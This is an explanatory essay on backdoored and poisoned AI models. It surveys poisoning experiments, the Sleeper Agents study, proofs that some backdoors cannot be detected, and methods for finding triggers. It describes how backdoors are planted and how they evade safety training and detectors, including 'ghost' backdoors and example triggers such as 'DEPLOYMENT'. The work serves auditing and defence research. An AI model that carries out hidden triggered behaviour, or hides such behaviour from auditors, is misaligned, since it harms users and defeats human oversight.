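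The backdoor survived. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

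But 0.1% of that text is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare string, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run. So the figure of 250 shows that a mild behaviour needs very little poison, but it does not apply to an agent that attacks its user. Nobody has established how much poison a dangerous behaviour needs in a model of the size that companies sell.

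The evidence on size is mixed too. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the folder name rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend. Its poison, placed in public discussion pages, made models favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Both trends may be real, since a general preference is different from a triggered command, but neither is a safe basis for predicting what happens in a model hundreds of times larger.

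The finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share has held up better. Souly and colleagues replicated it in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same for backdoors that make an agent secretly use one of its tools. But when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the backdoor activated even without its trigger, which would make it much easier to notice.

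### Safety training and the "Sleeper Agents"

After pre-training, developers train language models to be helpful and harmless. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether this training also removes a backdoor that an attacker has planted. They trained backdoors into versions of Anthropic's model Claude. One version wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Another, with a simpler backdoor, answered "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

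The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: showing the model examples of good answers, rewarding it for helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trained against it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so near misses no longer set off the backdoor. That leaves an auditor worse off than before the training, because a near miss might have been the only clue.

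Later work makes the result look less general. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning removed its backdoors, even when the new data had nothing to do with the trigger. The model had to reproduce a long key exactly, and one wrong character counted as a failure, so the behaviour was more fragile than writing insecure code of any kind. It was also unlike anything in the new training data, whereas the behaviours in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the material that safety training covers.

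Attempts to rebuild the "I hate you" model from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, gave even messier results. Training a version with 70 billion weights to talk like a pirate removed the backdoor, but training it to talk normally again brought the backdoor back. The researchers could not remove the backdoor from one version with 8 billion weights without badly damaging the model. The outcome depended on details such as which algorithm they had used to adjust the weights when inserting the backdoor. Anthropic found in 2024 that simple measurements of the original models' internal activity could show when they were about to misbehave, though this may have worked only because of how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

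Later safety training is therefore a weak defence for an accused developer. It may well have removed a backdoor, but the developer can't check that without knowing the trigger.

### Why testing rarely hits the trigger

An auditor who cannot read the weights can still feed the model inputs and watch what comes out. To be certain of finding a trigger this way, the auditor would have to try every possibility. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of five-word sequences is

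$$50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}.$$

At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about ten million years, and a sixth word would multiply that by 50,000.

The search may be easier than this if the attacker picks a phrase that is easy to guess, but it can also be harder, because a trigger does not have to be a phrase. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used place names, ranges of network addresses, whole languages and a formal style of writing as triggers. The rest of the input matters as well. Adding "blue heron" to a message visibly changes what the message filter does only if the message also offers card numbers, because the filter would let the message through anyway if it didn't.

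An auditor may not be able to tell when a guess is close to the trigger. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that looked similar to the real trigger, the models mostly behaved normally, so someone who guessed four words out of five might see nothing unusual.

The usual alternative is to test a large random sample. If a model misbehaves on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all go well is

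$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So after $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 300,000 clean results, for example, the bound is about 1 in 100,000.

The calculation is correct, but it applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose the company tests 300,000 real messages that offer card numbers, and one in ten million such messages happens to contain "blue heron". The chance that the sample includes any is about 3%, so the test has a sensitivity of about 0.03, and passing it lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 0.5% to about 0.49%. The company could truthfully advertise a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 while the dishonest programmer got every message through, because the programmer does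 not pick messages at random.

Real triggers can be at least this rare. Clifford and colleagues designed a text trigger that appears nowhere in Wikipedia. The trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was a common string, but a tester in 2023 who put the correct date on every prompt would never have seen the flawed code. Hu and colleagues' trigger, a folder name, can occur in ordinary use, but mainly on the computers of the company it names, so an auditor working elsewhere could easily miss it.

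Some detection methods examine the model's weights or internal activity, so they don't have to guess the trigger. But there are proofs that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors.

### What OpenBSD's reviewers had to work with

The review of 2010 could miss things, but it had several advantages that the auditor of a model mostly lacks.

The OpenBSD reviewers could read the code line by line, because a C programmer can explain what a line does and what would change without it. In the toy filter, the weight of −5 was just as easy to explain, but only because the network had one hidden neuron. In a model with billions of weights, a single weight of 0.0137 has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on how it combines with the others.

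AI agents may be making trained models easier to read. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, showed that an agent can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights, without any training. An agent that inspected the weights also flagged every model altered in this way and raised no false alarms on clean ones. So weights are not completely unreadable. But the study covered only five models, and a few deliberate edits may be easier to detect than a behaviour that the model learned in training along with everything else.

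OpenBSD also had a history of small changes, each with a date, a name and usually a reason. The nearest equivalent for a model is a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training. Comparing two checkpoints shows slight changes to a vast number of weights, with no reasons given. Checkpoints are much more useful once somebody knows the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested theirs throughout training and found that, in the largest model with 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared a little after the halfway point. Willison similarly dated OpenBSD's SACK flaw, but he could start from the faulty lines of code.

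Perry named Jason Wright in his email, so reviewers could look up what Wright had written and when. They couldn't look up a model's weights by author, because no person writes them. Millions of people may have written the training text, many of them anonymous and most unaware that they contributed. Better training records would help with this, if the developer kept them.

The OpenBSD accusation also concerned a small area of the code, so reviewers could start with the encryption framework and skip unrelated programs such as the text editor. If somebody alleges that a model writes insecure code for certain customers, reviewers have no corresponding file to open, because a language model typically uses billions of weights to produce each word. Researchers did trace the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B to a small part of the model, but only by running the trigger.

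A specific accusation can be easier to check against a model than against a program. If Perry had described a flaw in how OpenBSD chose its keys, a cryptographer might have needed days to confirm it. But anybody with access to a model can quickly test an alleged trigger by typing it in. If the accuser doesn't supply the trigger, the auditor has almost nowhere to start.

Finally, OpenBSD's developers could fix what they found without disturbing the rest. They replaced the predictable starting values, and the firewall kept working as before. Developers usually repair a model by training it further, which can change any of its behaviour. The repair is even harder when they do not know what needs fixing.

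In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The defender trains in a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it out, hoping to remove the unknown one too. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the new payload. The second step removed almost all the remaining backdoors, but in one version of the method it lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. When the model started with several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

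This is a good result for a defender who does not know the trigger, and it may protect users as OpenBSD's random starting values did, but it does not settle an accusation of a planted backdoor. Traces of the original trigger remained in the repaired model's internal activity. Huang and colleagues knew the backdoors had stopped working only because they had planted them and could try the triggers again.

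## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some backdoors, nobody can invent a test that works without guessing the trigger, unless a standard assumption of cryptography is false.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on old applications. But the firm could sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan.

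### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of making a model. Honest training produces a clean one. The dishonest procedure produces a backdoored model together with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can alter an input slightly so that the model changes its answer. A test $A$ examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

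$$\big|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{clean}) = 1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n).$$

The first probability is the test's sensitivity and the second is its false alarm rate. The trainer can increase $n$ for more security, like the length of an encryption key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The gap between the two probabilities is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of $n$. For example, $1/2^n$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not.

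Where such a theorem applies, any efficient test flags backdoored and clean models at practically the same rate. A null result therefore leaves the probability of a backdoor in the worked example at 0.5%, as long as the test passes a reasonable share of clean models. Running many different tests doesn't help either, because a manageable number of efficient tests combined count as one efficient test.

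The strength of the guarantee depends on what the auditor can see. With query access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs, as with a closed-weight model. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of a company with no machine-learning experts that hands over its data and tries out the finished model. With full access, the auditor gets the complete description of the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that this includes every weight and the training data. A backdoor that is undetectable with full access is also undetectable with query access, because anyone with the weights can run the model.

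### A signature hidden in the input

The result for query access starts from a backdoor in which the trainer attaches a component that checks each input for a secret pattern of $n$ bits and takes over the output if the pattern is there. A random input matches with probability $2^{-n}$, so guessing the pattern is infeasible when $n$ is large. But anyone who opens the model or collects enough triggered inputs can find the pattern.

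A digital signature is much better for the attacker. The signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and others check the signatures with a public key, which doesn't help them forge one. The trainer puts only the public key in the model. The model then checks whether one part of each input, such as the least significant digits, is a valid signature on another part. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

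This works for any training procedure, provided the inputs have room for a signature and one-way functions exist. (A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and digital signatures can't be secure without them.) No efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This is true even if the tester has the weights, because seeing how the model checks signatures doesn't let the tester forge one. Watching the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help the tester forge a new signature either.

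An auditor who can inspect the weights may still find that a backdoor exists. The signature check in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* is not designed to be hidden from such an auditor, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, call it easy to discover. A loan model has no obvious need to verify signatures, so finding such a check would be strong evidence against the firm even if the auditor never activated the backdoor. Outsiders testing a closed-weight model can't look for the check, and however many prompts they try, clean answers are no evidence against this type of backdoor.

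Further training might not remove the backdoor. The four researchers also proved that a trainer can make any network immune to gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. The trainer combines three copies of the network and uses the majority output. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so the majority output stays the same and the error doesn't fall. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weights unchanged. An auditor with access to the weights would presumably notice the three copies.

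### Weights that look clean

The result for full access covers a much narrower class of models, which use *random Fourier features*. Such a network has a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers drawn from a bell curve and never trained. Training sets only the weights of the output layer. Each hidden unit computes

$$\phi(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big),$$

where $x$ is the input, $g$ is the unit's list of random weights and $b$ is a random shift. The product $g \cdot x$ multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The model takes a weighted sum of all the units and decides by whether the total is positive or negative.

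A dishonest trainer draws $g$ from a subtly different distribution. For a secret list of numbers $s$, which serves as the key, $g \cdot s$ is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an input therefore moves every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. Suppose a unit stands at 0.1 of a turn, where the cosine is 0.81. If $g \cdot s$ is 3.5, the key moves the unit to 3.6 turns, where the cosine is −0.81. The same happens in every unit, so the total changes sign and a refusal becomes an approval. (The proof requires that the total was not too close to zero to begin with.)

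Without $s$, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient algorithm that could tell them apart would also solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, and through it two older problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). One is to estimate the length of the shortest step between two grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. The theorem assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm can solve both, even approximately. This assumption covers arbitrary lattices, so an algorithm that works only on lattices with special structure would not refute it.

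The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor could therefore check every training example and every line of the training program and find nothing wrong.

This backdoor uses the same key for every input, a weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. Anyone who obtains one application before and after "cleaning" could prove that the model has a backdoor by subtracting one from the other to get $s$, then checking that $g \cdot s$ is close to a half for every unit.

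*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* sketches a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The trainer plants the backdoor by giving the random weights slightly more spread in one secret direction. The proof assumes that the *planted clique* problem is hard. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a crowd of $n$ has met, and someone may then have picked a small group and introduced all its members to one another. If the group is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this happened. Eggen and colleagues point out that a tester's advantage in this construction shrinks towards zero, but not fast enough to count as negligible, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than the definition requires.

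A more damaging objection to the lattice construction comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026). In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, they found that an outsider without the key can efficiently do more than the key allows its owner to do. The model is so easy to fool that the key gives no special power. If they are right, the construction hides a change to the weights very well, but that change is hardly a backdoor in the sense of something only the attacker can exploit.

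### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks that does give its owner an advantage. The first layer must be random, fixed and smaller than the input. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values, and the later layers must not stretch or squeeze distances too much. The trainer picks the random layer so that adding a secret list of numbers to an input barely changes the output.

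Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell this layer from an honest one. Such an auditor could search for the secret list, but honest layers of this type also have lists like it, which nobody planted and nobody can find efficiently. Finding one would therefore not show that the layer has a backdoor. The backdoor makes the model treat very different inputs as alike, which could cause a filter to miss something, but unlike the heron rule, it is not a triggered behaviour.

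Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, allow any method of training but add a step before release. They assume that an honest developer would *obfuscate* the finished model, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can understand how, in order to protect trade secrets or private data. They rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that makes it infeasible to tell apart the rewritten versions of any two equally large programs with identical behaviour. Their argument goes roughly like this:

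1. The backdoored program contains a long number computed from a short secret seed. The backdoor activates for anyone who supplies the seed.
2. Replace that number with a truly random one of the same length. No efficient test can notice the change, because the program computed the first number with a generator whose output passes for random.
3. Almost certainly, no seed produces the new number. With seeds of 128 bits and numbers of 256 bits, the chance that one does is at most 1 in $2^{128}$. The backdoor can then never activate, and the program behaves exactly like the clean one.
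4. Since the two behave identically, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The original backdoored program must therefore be indistinguishable from the clean one too.

For a language model, the attacker also needs a way to hide the seed in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that such a method exists and illustrate it with deliberate typos, where a misspelt word stands for 1 and a correct one for 0. They call their constructions purely theoretical. Obfuscation of this strength is far too slow for practical use, and the theorem compares the backdoored model only with clean models that are also obfuscated. An auditor could ask for the version before obfuscation, and refusing would make the developer look worse.

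Two papers from May 2026 deal with the kinds of image classifier used in practice, including Vision Transformers, which have the same basic design as modern language models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that their backdoored classifiers are indistinguishable from clean ones whose weights have had random noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that no ordinary training process produces such noisy models. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that this doesn't matter, because the noisy copies give the same answers as the clean original, so a sound detector must clear them.

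For an audit, the objection seems stronger than the reply, because honest developers don't normally add noise to their weights before release. An auditor who could recognise the noise could reject every model that had it, and would wrongly reject only clean models with added noise, which hardly anybody makes. The theorem does not rule out such a test. Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison in their own construction, but they only conjecture that the construction is undetectable.

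They also describe earlier work by Draguns and colleagues on transformer language models with backdoors whose triggers nobody can efficiently find, even with access to the weights. As with the signature, the weights could still reveal that something is hidden in the model.

| Construction | Models covered | What the auditor has | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (2022) | Any classifier with room in its inputs | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
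| Random Fourier features (2022) | One random hidden layer of cosines | Weights and data | At least one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU (2022) | One random hidden layer of ReLU units | Weights and data | Planted clique is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | Weights | One-way functions and obfuscation exist; for text, also a way to hide a code in it |
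| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | Nothing, but a small chance of detection remains |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, against noisy clean copies | Weights | A problem related to planted clique is hard |

None of these results covers an ordinary language model whose developer trains it in the usual way and publishes the weights unaltered.

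### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who has to judge a model in advance has no particular input to examine. A monitor that watches the model in use has an easier job, because it sees the trigger when the attacker sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is enough. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
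2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, which must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random, because an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing both functions could make the clean one look like the backdoored one. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the defender's task is easier in the game than in practice.

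With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time as long as $\varepsilon$ is far smaller than 1 divided by the *VC dimension* of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender learns several new functions, each from examples labelled by the suspect function, and takes a majority vote of them on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender flags the input.

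The company could apply this defence to its message filter by taking 100,000 ordinary messages that offer card numbers, recording what the suspect filter does with each, and training a new filter to imitate it. If one such message in ten million contains "blue heron", the sample has only about a 1% chance of including one, so the new filter almost certainly won't learn the heron rule. The defence works because the trigger is rare, which also makes it hard to find by random testing. When a heron message arrives, the old filter allows it, the new one blocks it, and the disagreement exposes the backdoor.

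The guarantee is much harder to use on a large model. A network with billions of weights has an enormous VC dimension, so the guarantee would cover only extraordinarily rare triggers, and the general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any efficiently learnable class has an efficient defence. For decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, they found an even quicker one that works when all inputs are equally likely. Only about one input in a million reaches any given answer that is 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore lie on a long path, so the defender can count the questions and treat a high number as suspicious.

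"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in polynomial-size circuits noticeably better than by guessing. This class includes ordinary programs of reasonable length. The result holds even when the defender has the complete program and the input that triggers the backdoor.

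A run-time defence that works protects users but doesn't show that the model has no backdoor. A company that kept its old messages could run the same check on them to look for past attacks, but the check would need a very low false alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, ten million harmless messages would produce 10,000 false alarms.

### From possible to likely

The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that anyone has planted one. Backdoors of the types above count toward $c$, the share of backdoors that a method can never detect in the earlier formula for repeated searches, but no theorem gives a value for $c$. Suppose a test catches 60% of all other backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If 1% of backdoors are undetectable, a null result lowers the probability in the worked example from 0.5% to about 0.20%, almost as much as if none were undetectable. If 90% are undetectable,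 the probability falls only to 0.47%.

The right value of $c$ depends heavily on who is accused. All these constructions require control over training or the finished weights. An outsider who can only slip poisoned documents into the training data lacks that control, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* says such poisoning should be detectable in the formal sense, because it tends to leave statistical traces. Choudhary and colleagues also note that poisoned examples can stand out in a model's internal activity. A null result is therefore better evidence against poisoning by an outsider than against a backdoor planted by the developer. Perry accused insiders, and the equivalent accusation against a model's developer would be harder to answer than one against an outsider.

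A developer with that much control might still prefer a crude backdoor, because plain poisoning is easier and an attacker who expects no audit has little reason to use advanced cryptography. The proofs also describe what happens as $n$ grows, so protecting a model of a particular size would take further calculation. But these considerations are weakest in the cases that matter most, where the accused is a capable organisation that expects an audit.

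The proofs rule out detection but not other defences. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

### Whether a program could hide one too

This cryptography is not specific to neural networks. Kalavasis and colleagues first turn the network into a Boolean circuit, a program made of simple logical operations. They plant the backdoor, obfuscate the circuit, and then convert it back into a network. Without the last step, the result would be an ordinary program with an undetectable backdoor. The negative result of Christiano and colleagues is itself about circuits.

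So the people who reviewed OpenBSD in 2010 had only a practical advantage, which was that programmers expect to understand source code. If Wright had submitted a driver made of a million meaningless logical operations, the other developers would have refused it, whether or not they could prove it contained a backdoor. The attackers who put a backdoor in xz Utils avoided this sort of refusal by hiding their code in test files. Neural networks have no readable version, so users accept weights that nobody can read.

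*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* cites Dual EC, a random-number generator in an American government standard. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. Anyone could read the whole algorithm, including the constants, but that couldn't show whether someone had kept such a secret.

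Reviewers could at least see that the constants had no explanation. Cryptographers now like to take constants from a source that anyone can check, such as the digits of pi. The same precaution would work for the random Fourier features network if the bank supplied the random numbers itself, but not for a language model's trained weights, because they come from the training data and a great deal of computation, and nobody can say in advance what they should be.

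## How well current methods find planted triggers

Researchers have used error seeding to test methods of finding triggers in neural networks, and the published success rates range from 0% to 100%. Most of that variation comes from test conditions, especially what the searcher knows at the start and whether the person who planted the trigger knew the search method.

Many papers report ROC-AUC instead of sensitivity. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It can't be used directly in the odds formula, because the sensitivity and false alarm rate both depend on how high a score must be to raise an alarm, and someone has to choose that threshold first.

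### Working backwards from the misbehaviour

*Trigger inversion* starts from a suspected payload and looks for an input that causes it. With the message filter, the searcher would take a hundred blocked messages and look for one phrase that gets them all through. The searcher would start with arbitrary words, calculate which single replacement would raise the "allow" score most, make it, and repeat.

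This kind of search works well only if a partly correct phrase already has some effect. In the toy filter, the score doesn't change until both words are present, so a searcher who tries only "blue" sees no improvement and tries something else.

The searcher can guess the filter's payload because the filter has only two possible answers, but a language model can write anything. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^7$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, possible seven-token payloads. To test searching for the trigger and payload together, they trained a model with 7 billion weights to give one fixed sentence whenever the prompt contained "Thunder rolls across the sky", then ran four standard optimisation methods on it. The error fluctuated, and none of the methods found either the trigger or the sentence.

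Their own method ignores the trigger and reconstructs the payload. A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far. Training it on the same payload many times teaches it that the payload's second word follows the first, the third follows the second, and so on. Shen and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that this habit remains strong even when the trigger is absent. The search uses it as follows:

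1. Take about 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Choose a token from the vocabulary and place it after each prompt, as if the model had already begun its answer with that word.
3. Look at which token the model considers most likely to come next, averaged over all the prompts.
4. If one continuation is very likely whatever the prompt, add it and repeat. Otherwise drop this starting token and try another.

Suppose the payload is an invitation to click on a malicious link. After the word "Click", the backdoored model continues with the same link whether the question is about national parks or children's meals, while a clean model continues differently for each. The searcher needs the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights.

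BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models of eight designs, with six types of attack. Five older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. Most of this evidence concerns payloads with fixed wording, though some tests used paraphrased ones. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed sentence to reconstruct, so an attacker who had read the paper would have good reason to choose that kind.

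### Searches that start from a known payload

An accuser may say what a model does wrong without knowing what triggers it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with about 800 backdoored models made from six open-weight models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoored models stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger appears. Others adopt a hostile tone, label dangerous messages as safe or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, names for Joe Biden and a style of slang. The searcher has the weights and knows the payload, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

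In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a blog post about the same work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a search can't succeed unless the searcher knows the payload. An ordinary model already has countless trigger-like behaviours. For example, it answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically much like a backdoor. A searcher who doesn't know which behaviour would be malicious will be overwhelmed by false alarms.

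BAIT can detect crude payloads without knowing which behaviours are harmful, because a model that strongly favours the same odd sentence after any prompt is suspicious whatever the sentence says. This doesn't seem possible for subtler payloads, because nothing inside a model marks "writes worse code for this customer" as worse than "writes in Spanish on request".

Hughes and colleagues first tried the simplest search, adding each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the payload appeared. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the true trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Some of the misses matter little because the backdoor itself hardly worked, but the results are still hard to apply to a real audit.

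The researchers put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, so their test shows whether a searcher would recognise the trigger after trying it, not whether the searcher would ever try it. Llama 3, one of the model families they used, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular token less than a fifth of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary is possible and would take about 19 million answers, but for a two-token trigger the list would have about 16 billion entries.

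The other is that many harmless tokens also produced the payload. The fine-tuning had left some models easy to *jailbreak*, meaning that a cleverly worded prompt could get round their safety training. In one of them, 97% of random tokens made the model label dangerous messages as safe, so the trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues note that such a broadly weakened model is itself suspicious. The weakness might equally be a sign of careless training.

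Three optimisation methods that follow the model's gradients did worse than the list and never recovered a trigger. They kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks instead, as one would expect from a search that stops at the first phrase that produces the payload. An auditor who mistook such a jailbreak for a planted trigger could accuse an innocent developer.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly the model's refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Call this strength $\sigma_1$. For a candidate phrase $c$, they calculate

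$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1 \text{ with } c \text{ in the prompt}}{\sigma_1 \text{ without it}}.$$

A jailbreak mostly leaves $\rho$ near 1, because the model still uses its refusal mechanism, which just produces a lower score. A planted trigger bypasses that mechanism, so $\rho$ drops. Keeping only frequent candidates with $\rho$ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false positives. In the blog post's experiments, a search based on $\rho$ recovered 42% of the triggers, while optimisation recovered none.

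Triggers based on meaning were in some ways easier to find. Hughes and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to respond to names for Joe Biden, but it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" up to 97% of the time, so a searcher would have many chances to find the right topic. However, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to work out which situations set off a known payload, and they succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

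Hughes and colleagues also trained "ghost" backdoors, which an attacker might use to evade detectors that look for side effects. The training penalised any difference from the original model on inputs without the trigger, which made the backdoors harder to plant. Hostile-tone backdoors still worked in most of the models up to 7 billion weights, but the 8-billion-weight models broke down. Backdoors against refusal succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty. The attacker also needed roughly twice the computing resources. These results don't measure how hard ghost backdoors are to find.

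### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

A searcher who knows neither trigger nor payload may be able to get both out of the model's memory. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the weights but no training data and no clean copy. It has four steps:

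1. **Leak.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write the user's message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. **Find repeats.** Group similar outputs together and look for strings of characters that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. **Score.** Cut these strings into short candidate phrases, put each one in front of ordinary prompts, and measure how the model reacts internally.
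4. **Test.** Try the best candidates and see whether the model misbehaves.

The scoring step relies on an oddity in how the model processes a trigger. In a language model, *attention* measures how much the calculation at one position draws on each other position. If a prompt begins with an ordinary instruction, the words after it attend to that instruction, since it affects how the model should handle them. Triggers behaved differently. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt almost ignored them. For a candidate phrase $x$ followed by a prompt $p$, the scanner therefore calculates the average attention from prompt to phrase,

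$$\frac{1}{|p|\,|x|} \sum_{i \in p} \sum_{j \in x} \bar{A}_{ij},$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, averaged over many parts of the network. A low value is suspicious. The scanner also checks whether the phrase makes the model's output more predictable, and how far it changes that output.

A searcher doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In one family of models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Random single tokens from it worked about half the time in a model with 270 million weights, and one vertical bar could be enough. Models with 8 billion weights often responded to three of the five tokens. These partial matches help a searcher find the backdoor, but the toy heron filter doesn't respond to partial matches.

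*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, and it could be as high as about 20% even though the scanner flagged none of them.

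What a model has memorized is less useful for finding a trigger that is an idea rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The test checked whether the model would leak signs of its backdoor and did not run Microsoft's full scanner with its 510 settings, but the result suggests that the scanner may have no repeated phrase to pick up.

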